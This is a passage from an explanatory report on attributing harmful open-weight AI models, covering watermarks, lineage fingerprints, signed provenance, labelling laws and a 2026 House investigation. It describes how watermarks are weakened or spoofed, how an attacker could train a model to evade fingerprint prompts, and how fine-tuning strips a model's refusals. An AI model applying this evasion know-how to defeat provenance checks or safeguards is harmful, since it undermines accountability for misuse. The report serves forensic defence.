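The marks mostly survive compression, because compression methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging and further training change that behaviour and so remove much of the mark. The 93 per cent figure for merging is for a mark in an extra component that the main open models lack, so Gloaguen and colleagues do not count that mark as durable.

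The same research group later trained watermarks to withstand merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated a merge at every step of the watermark training. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. Detection of GaussMark, which had no such training, fell from about 89 per cent to 34 per cent after an equal merge.

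Further training still weakens the improved mark. In the same experiments, detection fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent on the subject of the new training, and to between 28 and 40 per cent on other subjects. Merging two of these retrained models restored some of the signal.

A weakened mark can still be useful if there is enough text. At the 17 per cent detection rate in the table, a single phishing email from that model would escape detection about five times out of six. But if an investigator recovers a hundred long, separate texts from the model, she should expect about 17 flags. An unmarked source would give about one, and would almost never give 17 by chance. This reasoning holds only if the 1 per cent false-match rate applies to the kind of text she has, so she would first need to run the detector on similar unmarked text.

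All these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the models most capable of serious harm are more than ten times larger. Scharff and colleagues consider scaling up their method conceptually straightforward. They may be right, but these experiments did not test it.

### Images

Tracing images matters because, as Casper and colleagues note, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer can make an image generator mark every picture it produces by altering its training data or by retraining its decoder, the part that turns the model's internal representation into pixels. For one image generator, Xue and colleagues report a 90 per cent detection rate at 1 per cent false matches, with a 4.6 per cent loss on a standard quality measure. As with text, later changes to the model or the picture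 can weaken the mark, and the abuse cases involve modified models.

Most image models in circulation may have no watermark. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) surveys the alternatives, including origin attribution, which looks for traces a model leaves without anyone planting them. The investigator collects the weights of candidate models and checks which model best fits the image. This only works for models whose weights the investigator can get, so open publication helps.

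*Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* (Meshram and Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a way to identify which diffusion model made an image. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The method adds noise with a coarse or fine pattern to an encoded image, has a model remove it, and records how the errors spread between coarse and fine detail, which gives a profile of 960 numbers. A classifier trained on these profiles picked the right model out of eight 99.9 per cent of the time, in a test with 500 images from each. The rate was 96.2 per cent for images made from a different kind of prompt. Two earlier methods reached 45 and 31 per cent on the same task, partly because five of the eight models shared a decoder.

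An investigator might not do as well, because the published formula computes the test image's profile by running the unknown source model, which she doesn't have. If the experiments followed the formula, they show that the method can tell eight models apart when it can run them, which is easier than telling their pictures apart. The blur test supports this reading, since accuracy with the trained classifier stayed at 95.6 per cent or higher when the test images were heavily blurred, as one would expect if the picture itself contributed little.

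Even a perfect version would have a second limitation, which Meshram and Chandrasekaran acknowledge. The method picks the best match from a fixed list, so it names one of the eight models even when a ninth made the picture. The 99.9 per cent figure applies only when the true source is on the list. If just 60 per cent of the images in an investigation came from listed models, at most 60 per cent of the answers could be right, and nothing in the result would identify the wrong ones. Requiring a close match before naming a model would help when the true source is very different from the listed models. It would help much less when the source is an unlisted derivative of a listed model, because the two may look almost identical, and the wrong answer would then point to the original developer. Anyone can publish a new derivative at any time, so no list stays complete.

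### Forgery and misplaced blame

A watermark match can also mislead because someone has deliberately forged the mark. In this attack, which researchers call spoofing, a person without the key produces text that the detector accepts as marked. Spoofing a hosted model can damage its provider's reputation, since the forger can attach the provider's mark to text its filters would have refused. The provider has some defence because it can search its logs for the text and show that its model never wrote it.

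A criminal can cast suspicion on the developer of an open-weight model without forging anything. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone running the weights can get past the model's refusals and generate harmful text that carries the genuine watermark. The watermark would correctly identify the model but, like weights found on a seized server, would not show who ran it. Some watermarks for hosted models encode the user's identity, but a developer that publishes the same file for everyone has no individual users to identify.

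Distillation can spread a watermark by accident. A model trained on enough watermarked text may learn to favour the same green tokens, and one version of the teacher-and-student method relies on this effect. If a company secretly trained its model on a rival's watermarked outputs, the new model's text could match the rival's key. An investigator would then name the rival, which had neither built nor released the model. The match would still be valuable evidence in a dispute about distillation, such as the American accusations against Moonshot.

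Key holders can also forge a watermark. In the green-list method, the same key generates and detects the watermark, so anyone who can test a text can also write one that passes. If a government that holds a foreign company's key announces a match, the match is only as credible as the government's account of who had access to the key. Tests of the model's weights, covered in the next section, can provide an independent check if investigators have the model file.

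### Who would hold the key, and why a developer would add a mark

Outsiders can do very little to detect a watermark without its key, even when the developer says the model is marked. Anthropic states that its models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark originally from Google DeepMind, but it has not disclosed the settings. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) describes trying in September to find the mark in Claude Fable 5.1 using only prompts and responses, without access to Anthropic's detector. Ten versions of a published keyless test detected no watermark.

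A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable's word choices that was absent from two Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so under those rules the result was "inconclusive". An unmarked open model also produced a shift of the same size. By November Anthropic listed the two comparison models as marked, and one of them now showed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. Even for a declared watermark, this extensive testing gave only a probable answer, and a victim abroad with one suspicious email could not repeat it.

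The choice of key holder therefore largely decides whether a watermark helps anyone outside the company:

- If the developer keeps the key, as Xue and colleagues assume, it can decline to run the test or deny a match.
- If the developer publishes the key, anyone can check a text, but anyone can also write text that passes.
- If a court-appointed laboratory or another neutral body holds the key, a victim has somewhere to go. The developer has to agree to this before the harm occurs, and both governments have to trust the body.

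Open weights make a private detector easier to audit. An investigator can generate texts from the published model, mix them with human writing and the disputed text, and send the batch to the key holder without labels. If the answers on the known texts are right, the answer on the disputed text deserves some trust. A developer that wanted to deny a match would have to guess which text was the disputed one.

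Developers have reasons to add a watermark. It could help show that a rival is selling their model under another name, and much watermarking research aims to protect intellectual property. Some laws also require marking, which gives a foreign company a motive if it wants to sell in those markets. Neither reason obliges the company to help a foreign victim. In a commercial dispute, the developer decides when to run the detector and would do so to help its own case. After a cyberattack, a match can bring the developer only bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. The watermark also lowers output quality for every user.

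Developers of open-weight models gain least from watermarking, but investigators need the watermark most for those models. Anthropic has logs of what Claude writes on its own servers, so its watermark adds a second source of evidence. When an open-weight model runs on private hardware, the watermark might be the only evidence in the output of which model wrote it. A government can't infer much from a negative test, because the developer may never have added a watermark, an ordinary user may have removed it by further training, or the text may be too short for the test to detect one.

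## Tracing a model to its developer by its weights and behaviour

A watermark helps only if the developer added one before release. Investigators can often trace a model without the developer's help if they have the model file, perhaps from a seized server, or can send questions to a running service whose owner won't say which model it uses.

An unaltered copy is easy to identify because its file has the same hash as the one the developer published. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so tracing a derivative model requires a lineage test, which compares two models statistically to judge whether one descends from the other. The best-supported lineage tests require both models' weights.

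### Comparing weights

Developers start training a model from random weights. Two runs with different starting weights end with very different weights, even on the same data, whereas fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. The simplest test therefore compares the corresponding weights of two models and scores their similarity, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated models.

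Comparing weights stops working when someone alters the model heavily. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models that others had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, a model from the American company Meta. Four scored 0.94 or higher for similarity to the original, but the two with the most further training scored only about 0.5. Six models made by cutting whole parts out of Llama-2-7B scored zero, because their weights no longer lined up with the original's.

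A raw similarity score also doesn't show how often unrelated models would score as high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, solved this for models of the same design. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order is arbitrary, since shuffling them leaves the model's answers unchanged. The random starting values determine which unit ends up in which position, and fine-tuning normally keeps that order. The test has four steps:

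1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in one with a similar unit in the other.
2. Check whether the pairs keep their order, with the first unit matching the first, the second matching the second, and so on.
3. Calculate the chance of such an orderly pairing if the models had separate random starts, in which case every order is equally likely.
4. Combine the results from all the layers.

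The result is a p-value, the chance that two unrelated models would match at least this well. It is exact if one model's training meets some common assumptions, no matter how the other was trained. An expert could therefore test a foreign company's model without trusting the company's account of how the model was made.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

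Zhu and colleagues checked for false matches by training two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training and reported no false match. One of the sixteen p-values was 0.027, which would count as a match at the common 5 per cent cut-off, but one value that low among sixteen is unsurprising.

Anyone who knows the method can defeat it by shuffling the units. A second version uses two sets of weights in each model that have to be shuffled together, and checks whether both sets pair the units of the two models in the same way. Its p-values are no longer guaranteed to be valid, but they were as expected for the 141 unrelated pairs and almost zero for every related pair. The test still found the match after Zhu and colleagues retrained any one of a model's 32 main processing blocks from scratch. It also works on models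 with different designs, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

### A fingerprint from the model's attention

A fingerprint, in this field, is a set of measurements that stays similar across a model's descendants and differs between unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token matters as it reads. They measured how attention shifts when one word reverses the meaning of a sentence:

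1. Write 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect.
2. Run both prompts through the model, record how attention changes in each part of it, and reduce each change to three numbers.
3. Do the same with the second model, then score how similarly the two models' changes vary across the 60 pairs, from 0 to 1.

The last step allows a comparison between models of different sizes. Fingerprinting a model of 7 billion parameters takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. The fingerprint held up well in the published tests:

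| Change to the original | Models tested | Simple weight similarity | Attention fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on 5 million to 700 billion tokens | 6 | 0.51–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Merging with another model's weights | 8 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cutting out whole parts | 6 | 0.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Compression to 4 or 8 bits per weight | 6 | not reported | 0.945–1.00 |
| None (unrelated models) | 8 | not reported | 0.04–0.23 |

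The table suggests that any cut-off between 0.23 and 0.94 would separate related from unrelated models perfectly. A larger test in the same study was less tidy. It compared 36 relatives of Llama-2-7B with 33 unrelated models, and the reported accuracy figures imply these counts:

- With a cut-off of 0.25, the test found all 36 relatives but wrongly flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated models.
- With a cut-off of 0.90, it flagged no unrelated model but missed 8 of the 36 relatives.

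The second result is hard to explain. According to the study, the 36 relatives came from tables in which every Llama-2-7B derivative scores above 0.98, so a cut-off of 0.90 should have missed none of them. Either one set of figures is wrong or the larger test used different models, and an opposing expert would certainly ask which.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew some of the prompts and used training to hide the model's reaction to them. When the attacker knew 12 of the 60 pairs, the score on those pairs fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but the score on 60 fresh pairs stayed at 0.991. Investigators should therefore keep some prompts secret. The experiment used only one pair of models and a short training run, so a more determined attacker might do better.

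### Questioning a running model

Investigators who can only send prompts to a service have to compare models' answers instead of their weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same short random prompts to a suspect model and a candidate parent and counted how often both produced the same next token.

Agreement between the suspect model and a candidate ancestor is weak evidence of descent on its own, because two base models in the study gave the same token for 64 per cent of random prompts. The test therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which resemble the candidate but are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. It indicates descent only if the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with any control.

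The experiments covered more than 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. The derivatives were popular ones, with whatever modifications their makers had chosen. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of its positive results were correct. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false positives, because the test began to detect weaker similarities between models with no shared ancestry.

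The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random from a varied set, fewer than 10 per cent of the positive results were correct. Two medical models may answer alike because they learned from similar texts, so a suspect medical model needs other medical models as controls. Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against someone trying to evade it, and they warn that heavy fine-tuning can remove the resemblance.

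In a case like the South Korean bank breaches, this kind of test could help investigators check whether a reseller supplied the model it advertised. They would have to query the service before the reseller changed models. They would also need evidence that the test works on much larger models.

### Planted identifiers

A developer can make a model easier to recognise by planting an identifier before release. This can be a hidden pattern in the weights or a secret prompt that triggers a fixed, unusual answer. The developer can try the secret prompt on any running service.

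According to Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier work, planting an identifier in a model can reduce its quality or introduce security weaknesses, and targeted training can erase the identifier. Planting also cannot help with models that are already public. As with watermark keys, a victim would need the developer to cooperate and disclose the secret.

ProFlingo doesn't require a trigger to be planted in the model. It searches for strange prefixes that make the original model give a chosen answer, then tries them on the suspect model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the original model gave the chosen answer to all 50 questions, but six fine-tuned derivatives did so only 30 per cent of the time on average. After one kind of pruning, which removes the smallest weights, the rate was 6 per cent or lower. A correct response to a secret trigger may therefore be strong evidence that a model descends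 from the original, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Testing one suspect against hundreds of candidates

Investigators with no particular developer in mind will want to compare the suspect model with every plausible base model. If they run a test with a 1 per cent false-match rate against 500 candidates, none of which is the true parent, they should expect about five false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is over 99 per cent.

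The usual correction for multiple comparisons divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false match near 1 per cent across 500 comparisons, each one needs a false-match rate of 0.01 ÷ 500, or one in 50,000. Nikolić and colleagues use a slightly more efficient version of this correction. They pick the model that agrees most with the suspect model, then test whether its lead over all the others is too large to be chance.

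Zhu and colleagues' exact test easily meets the stricter threshold because its p-values for related models are so small. The attention fingerprint has no comparable guarantee. It flagged none of 33 unrelated models at the 0.90 cut-off, but a sample that small is compatible with an actual false-match rate as high as 9 per cent. Showing by testing alone that the rate is below one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 unrelated models with no false matches. A test with a sound mathematical basis therefore suits a wide search much better than one supported only by a few dozen comparisons.

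### Family trees of public models

A map showing which public models were derived from which others would shorten the list of candidates, but few uploaders supply the information needed to make one. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that uploaders had named a parent model for fewer than 30 per cent of the 1.5 million models then on Hugging Face.

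The weights can sometimes reveal the missing links. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that the distance between two models' weights closely follows the number of steps between them in the family tree, with a correlation of 0.99 in a tree of 21 models. Distance doesn't show which model came first, so they also measured how many unusually large or small weights each model had. Broad initial training increases the number of these outliers, and specialised fine-tuning reduces it. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence.

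The method assumes that each model has one parent, so it doesn't suit merged models. It also needs to know whether each model came from broad or specialised training. The 2025 atlas covers about 63,000 documented models, and its makers describe merging and distillation as largely unexplored problems. They also tried to fill gaps by assuming that a model was made the same way as its closest siblings. This assumption was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the most common method. That is accurate enough to help choose which models to test first, but hardly enough to support an accusation against anyone.

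If an investigation finds that the harmful behaviour came from a base model, a tree can also show which public descendants may share it. Private copies, including any that a criminal has altered, will not appear in the tree.

### What a match proves

A reliable match shows that two models share ancestry but not which came first, because the same result would appear if the suspect model descended from the candidate, the candidate from the suspect, or both from a third model. Publication dates usually settle the order.

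A match also does not necessarily identify the immediate parent. Zhang and colleagues tested a merged Japanese model against its three parents, and it scored 0.96 or higher with each. But all three parents derive from the same Mistral model, so the scores may reflect that shared origin more than the individual parents. An investigator might correctly trace a model to Mistral or Alibaba and still not know who made the version that caused the harm. Finding out would require upload records, accounts or evidence from the seized machine.

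Whether the harmful ability came from the base model is a separate question. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An investigator can give the same harmful task to the base model and the derivative:

- If both carry it out, the ability was there when the developer published the weights.
- If the base model refuses and the derivative complies, the modifier removed the refusal, though the underlying skill may still have come from the base.
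- If the base model tries and fails while the derivative succeeds, the modifier probably added the skill.

The second result will probably be the most common and the most disputed. The developer can point out that it trained the model to refuse, and the victim can reply that everyone knew how easily that training could be undone. A lineage test can't resolve that argument or identify who used the model.

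### How distillation misleads the tests

Zhu and colleagues' test defines a distilled model and its teacher as independent because their weights started from separate random values. A negative result therefore rules out copied weights but not distillation.

Published claims that a fingerprint survives distillation can mislead, because the fingerprint may match the model that supplied the starting weights rather than the teacher model that produced the training outputs. Zhang and colleagues report a similarity score of 0.99 between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training Qwen2.5-14B on outputs from its own R1. An investigator who relied on the score would name Alibaba, although the reasoning style came from DeepSeek.

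One result seems to show a fingerprint detecting a model's teachers, but the reported scores cannot all be right if the tests used the same prompts. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B and learned from the outputs of two other models, one of them MPT-7B. It scored 0.996 with Llama-2-7B and 0.785 with MPT-7B, while Llama-2-7B scored only 0.219 with MPT-7B. The score is the cosine of an angle, so a model almost identical to Llama-2-7B has to be almost as far from MPT-7B as Llama-2-7B is. Given the other two scores, FuseLLM-7B could have scored at most about 0.30 with MPT-7B.

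Comparing answers may work better for finding a teacher model, since a student trained on another model's outputs will tend to answer like it. Nikolić and colleagues treat resemblance from similar training data as a source of error, but it could be a clue here. If a suspect's weights match one company's model while its answers are unusually close to another's, distillation is a plausible explanation. But both models could also have learned from the same public data, so an American company would need more than similar answers to show that a Chinese rival had distilled its model, or the reverse.

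### Wrongful accusation and the courts

A small developer could lose customers over a false match, or face a foreign lawsuit that it cannot afford to defend. Zhang and colleagues warn that mistaken attribution could lead to accusations against legitimate open-source developers, and recommend human review alongside the technical test. If the developer is foreign, a government may also act on a match before a court has examined it.

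Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, American federal judges consider whether a scientific method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use and how widely the field accepts it. Lineage tests do well on testability. Their error rates are harder to establish because they depend on the kinds of models tested. Zhu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only four of that size, and the strongest open-weight models are larger. A party relying on a test should have to show its error rate on models of similar size and design to the disputed one.

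A p-value of 0.00002 is the chance that an unrelated model would match at least this well. A court could mistake it for the chance that the accused developer is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence and on how many models the investigators searched.

If the investigators share the suspect file, the accused company's expert can download the same base model, check its hash and repeat the comparison. The defence can't check a test that uses secret prompts, but the claimant could disclose them after recording the result, and a court-appointed expert could then repeat the test with new ones. An independent expert would also be useful because the people who know a model best often work for its developer or a competitor.

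General acceptance of tracing methods may take longest. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still listed tools for tracing harmful models to their origin among the research priorities for AI safety, which they drew up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A judge could reasonably admit an exact weight comparison that both sides' experts had reproduced, but refuse to let a case rest only on similarities between the models' answers.

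## Labels, signatures and inventories that make tracing possible

Investigators use lineage tests to reconstruct a model's origin after something has gone wrong. They could skip much of that work if developers, hosts and integrators had kept provenance records, which state where a model or a piece of content came from. These records can be attached to a model's output, to the model file, or to the product that contains the model.

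### Signed labels on content

The main standard for labelling content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Software that follows the standard attaches a manifest to a picture or video. The manifest contains a hash of the content and statements about the file, such as which program made it and whether AI generated it. The company behind the software signs the manifest with a private key, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the content has changed since.

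A valid signature proves that the key holder vouched for statements about this exact file, but those statements may be false. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image from another source.

The manifest survives exact copying and renaming. If someone edits the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the hash no longer matches. A screenshot has no manifest, and many social media sites delete metadata from uploads, so a missing manifest doesn't show where a picture came from.

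The provider of a hosted model can sign every picture before it leaves the server, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to publish its private key with the weights, which would let anyone sign anything in the developer's name. Tse and colleagues list the lack of enforceable labels among the misuse risks of open release.

### Laws that require marks on content

The European Union, China and California all require hidden marks on AI-generated content, but their rules differ in what the mark has to reveal.

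| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling measures | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; hosts from 1 January 2027 |
| Who must mark | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Companies that offer such services to the public in China | Makers of image, audio and video systems with over a million monthly users |
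| What the hidden mark shows | That AI made or altered the content | The same, plus the provider's name or code and a reference number | The provider, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier |
| Foreign developer that only publishes weights | Probably not bound | Not bound | Probably not bound, but hosts have a duty |

Article 50 requires providers to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments on which EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, gave existing systems a later deadline. That deadline has now passed, so the duty covers both old and new systems. Anyone who uses a system professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial.

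The AI Act applies to foreign providers that put systems on the EU market, and its general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover the marking duty in Article 50. But that duty applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A Chinese or American developer that only uploads weights therefore probably has no marking duty, while a company that builds an image app on those weights and sells it in Europe does. The first draft of a voluntary EU code, published in December 2025, included a measure meant to narrow this gap, under which developers of open-weight models would train marks into the weights.

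China's measures require a visible label as well as the hidden one, and forbid anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously. Platforms must check for the hidden label and flag content that appears to be AI-generated. A provider may leave off the visible label at a user's request, but must then keep logs for at least six months, which could help an investigator. These rules protect the public in mainland China, so they do not require a Chinese company that publishes model weights to provide labels for foreigners who download them.

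California's law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to phishing emails or malware. The hidden mark in pictures, sound and video must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the marking function and revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it.

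The California duty most relevant to foreign models falls on hosts. From January 2027, a website that offers model weights for download may not knowingly make available a generative system that leaves out the required marks. Hugging Face is an American company, so the state can enforce the rule against it even when a model's developer is abroad. The word "knowingly" weakens the rule, since a host with millions of models will not have tested most of them. Users could also get the same weights from ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site, and California would find it harder to act against that site.

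The Chinese and Californian marks are more useful for attribution than the European one, because a mark can satisfy Article 50 without identifying the model or its provider. None of the three laws will result in labels on content that a criminal generates by running open weights at home.

### Signatures on model files

A developer can also sign the model itself. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released the first full version of a common tool for this:

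1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It puts the hashes in a list, which the developer signs.
3. Anyone who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signed list.

A hash on a download page shows only that the file matches the one listed there, and an intruder who replaced the file could replace the hash too. A signature ties the file to the developer's key or account. The signing tool can also record the signature and its date in a public log, which helps show which of two related models came first.

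Signatures would be particularly useful in a dispute over a backdoor. If the backdoor is in the signed weights, the developer can hardly blame someone further along the supply chain. If the victim's copy fails signature verification, the developer has good evidence that someone changed it, though a signature can't show who did so or whether the original was safe.

An exact copy passes the check if the signature is distributed with it, and renaming the model does not change the weights' hashes. Fine-tuning or compression does change the hashes, so a derivative model fails the check. Whoever modifies the model could sign the new version along with a statement naming its parent model. This would create a chain back to the original developer, but a single unsigned step would break it.

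### Model cards and licence notices

Most of what an ordinary user can learn about an open-weight model comes from its model card, the description page the developer publishes with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 named a licence, but only 106 had a policy on acceptable uses. Popular models were no better documented than the rest.

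Some of the study's figures make the cards look better than they are. The study counts 256 cards with terms related to chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, but the search accepted any word beginning with "capabilit", which a developer might well use to praise the model's performance.

The greater problem for tracing is hidden heritage, as Chae and colleagues call it. Model cards rarely disclose in any standard form whether the developer trained the model on another model's outputs. Horwitz and colleagues found that most uploaders on Hugging Face don't name a parent model. Someone who renames a model can write a new card, while someone who fine-tunes it may leave the old card in place, with safety results that no longer apply.

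Licence notices should be more durable. About 61 per cent of the 500 models use permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people alter and republish the model if they keep the original copyright notice. If the maker of a derivative follows the licence, the developer's name should therefore still appear somewhere in its files. But these are copyright licences, and Chae and colleagues think weights may not qualify for copyright, because copyright requires a human author. If they are right, a developer may have no way to enforce the notice.

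Permissive licences also conflict with limits on use. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but it publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without such limits, and the model cards don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence for open-weight models with these changes:

- It refers to "Model" and "Output" in place of terms for software code.
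- A model card replaces the copyright notice.
- The grant covers other intellectual property and related rights as well as copyright.
- The licence states whether people may use outputs for distillation or other training.
- An acceptable use policy becomes part of the licence.
- A new section deals with training data and prompts.

They also offer a template for a "safety card" that records the base model and version, any merging or further training, and any other model whose outputs or feedback influenced the result.

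The second licence change would probably help tracing most. If people who republish a model had to keep its card, as they now keep the copyright notice, the model's history would stay with its weights. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively and that licences are hard to enforce across borders. They suggest outside audits and want hosts to remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

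Those measures could work reasonably well for companies that care about their reputation. But a developer that had covertly distilled a rival's model would have to admit this on the form. Developers may also resist the new licence because it restricts fields of use, so their models would no longer meet the standard definition of open source.

### Inventories of the models inside a product

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. Security teams use it to find every product that contains a faulty component. An AI bill of materials also lists the models. A useful entry would give the model's version, the hash of its weights, the model it was derived from, who modified it and who runs it. If researchers found a backdoor in a base model, an integrator with such a list could work out within minutes which products to switch off. A patient harmed by a chatbot could find out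 which model had answered her, provided the company kept old versions of the list.

An inventory covers only the copies someone has entered. A search by name misses a renamed model, but a search by hash still finds it. Altering a model changes its hash, so a search for the original hash misses the altered copy unless its entry also names the parent model. An integrator that rents a model from a supplier depends on the supplier to report changes. Attackers don't file inventories, but the settings files that the South Korean bank hacker left exposed served much the same purpose.

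### The House investigation of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino of the Committee on Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

The inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding program. The chairmen added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees. The committees also reviewed written answers and internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and met privately with agencies, industry and academics. Outsiders can't check part of the evidence because it is in a classified annex.

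The details about the companies come mainly from their own answers, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarise:

- **Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on American service providers' computers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
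- **DoorDash** engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models could take six months, but said it could stop most other uses almost immediately.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

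The report's first finding is that Chinese models are already widely used but hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so their spending would not have revealed the models. The chairmen compare the situation with that of Huawei, the Chinese company whose network equipment Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Officials could at least locate that equipment, whereas a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

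The other findings are that low cost and strong performance attract American companies, Chinese developers distill American models, Beijing uses open weights to create dependence, and security risks are growing.

The Anysphere case is the best evidence for the finding on tracking, because the company's customers were using a derivative of a Chinese model under an American brand. DoorDash is partial counterevidence, since it could say which model families it used. But its count excludes deployments that cost less than $5,000 to run, and these can still do harm. Three companies are also too few to show how common hidden derivatives are. The chairmen also cite the Chinese share of downloads, but download counts provide little information about who uses a model.

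One group of the twelve recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want a standard for establishing where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work.

Any such inventory would need hashes as well as names. The chairmen cite an estimate that, for about $4,400, someone could reduce the refusal rate of a Z.ai model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. An inventory that recorded only the base model's name would list the original and modified versions identically.

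None of the companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. 蕃新聞's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026) reports that Airbnb had earlier said the great majority of its AI used American models and that it ran Chinese ones only through approved American providers. That is compatible with the chairmen's figures, because a single application can handle many conversations. According to 凤凰网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), when DoorDash received its letter, a spokesperson said the company supported American leadership in AI and wanted the benefits to reach more than a few big firms, but did not address how DoorDash tests the models.

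In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the DoorDash inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The chairmen do have a political aim, since they want Washington to support American open-weight models. But in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they also acknowledged the companies' practical reasons, including price and less dependence on a few American providers. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages of the report and found no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken the law.

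The Trump administration is considering a simpler measure that would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it as a way to discourage use without a ban, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear in November whether it would become a formal rule. A notice that Airbnb uses Qwen would inform its customers, but an investigator would still need the exact version and the dates of use. The plan also leaves out American and European models, whose flaws can harm customers just as badly.

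## Identifying the attacker and deciding whether to name a state

An inventory or a lineage test can lead an investigator to the company that trained a model, but that company is rarely the attacker. Finding the operator requires cyber attribution, which security companies and intelligence agencies practiced long before AI agents appeared. Most of their methods don't require them to know whether a model was used, or which one.

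### How analysts identify an attacker

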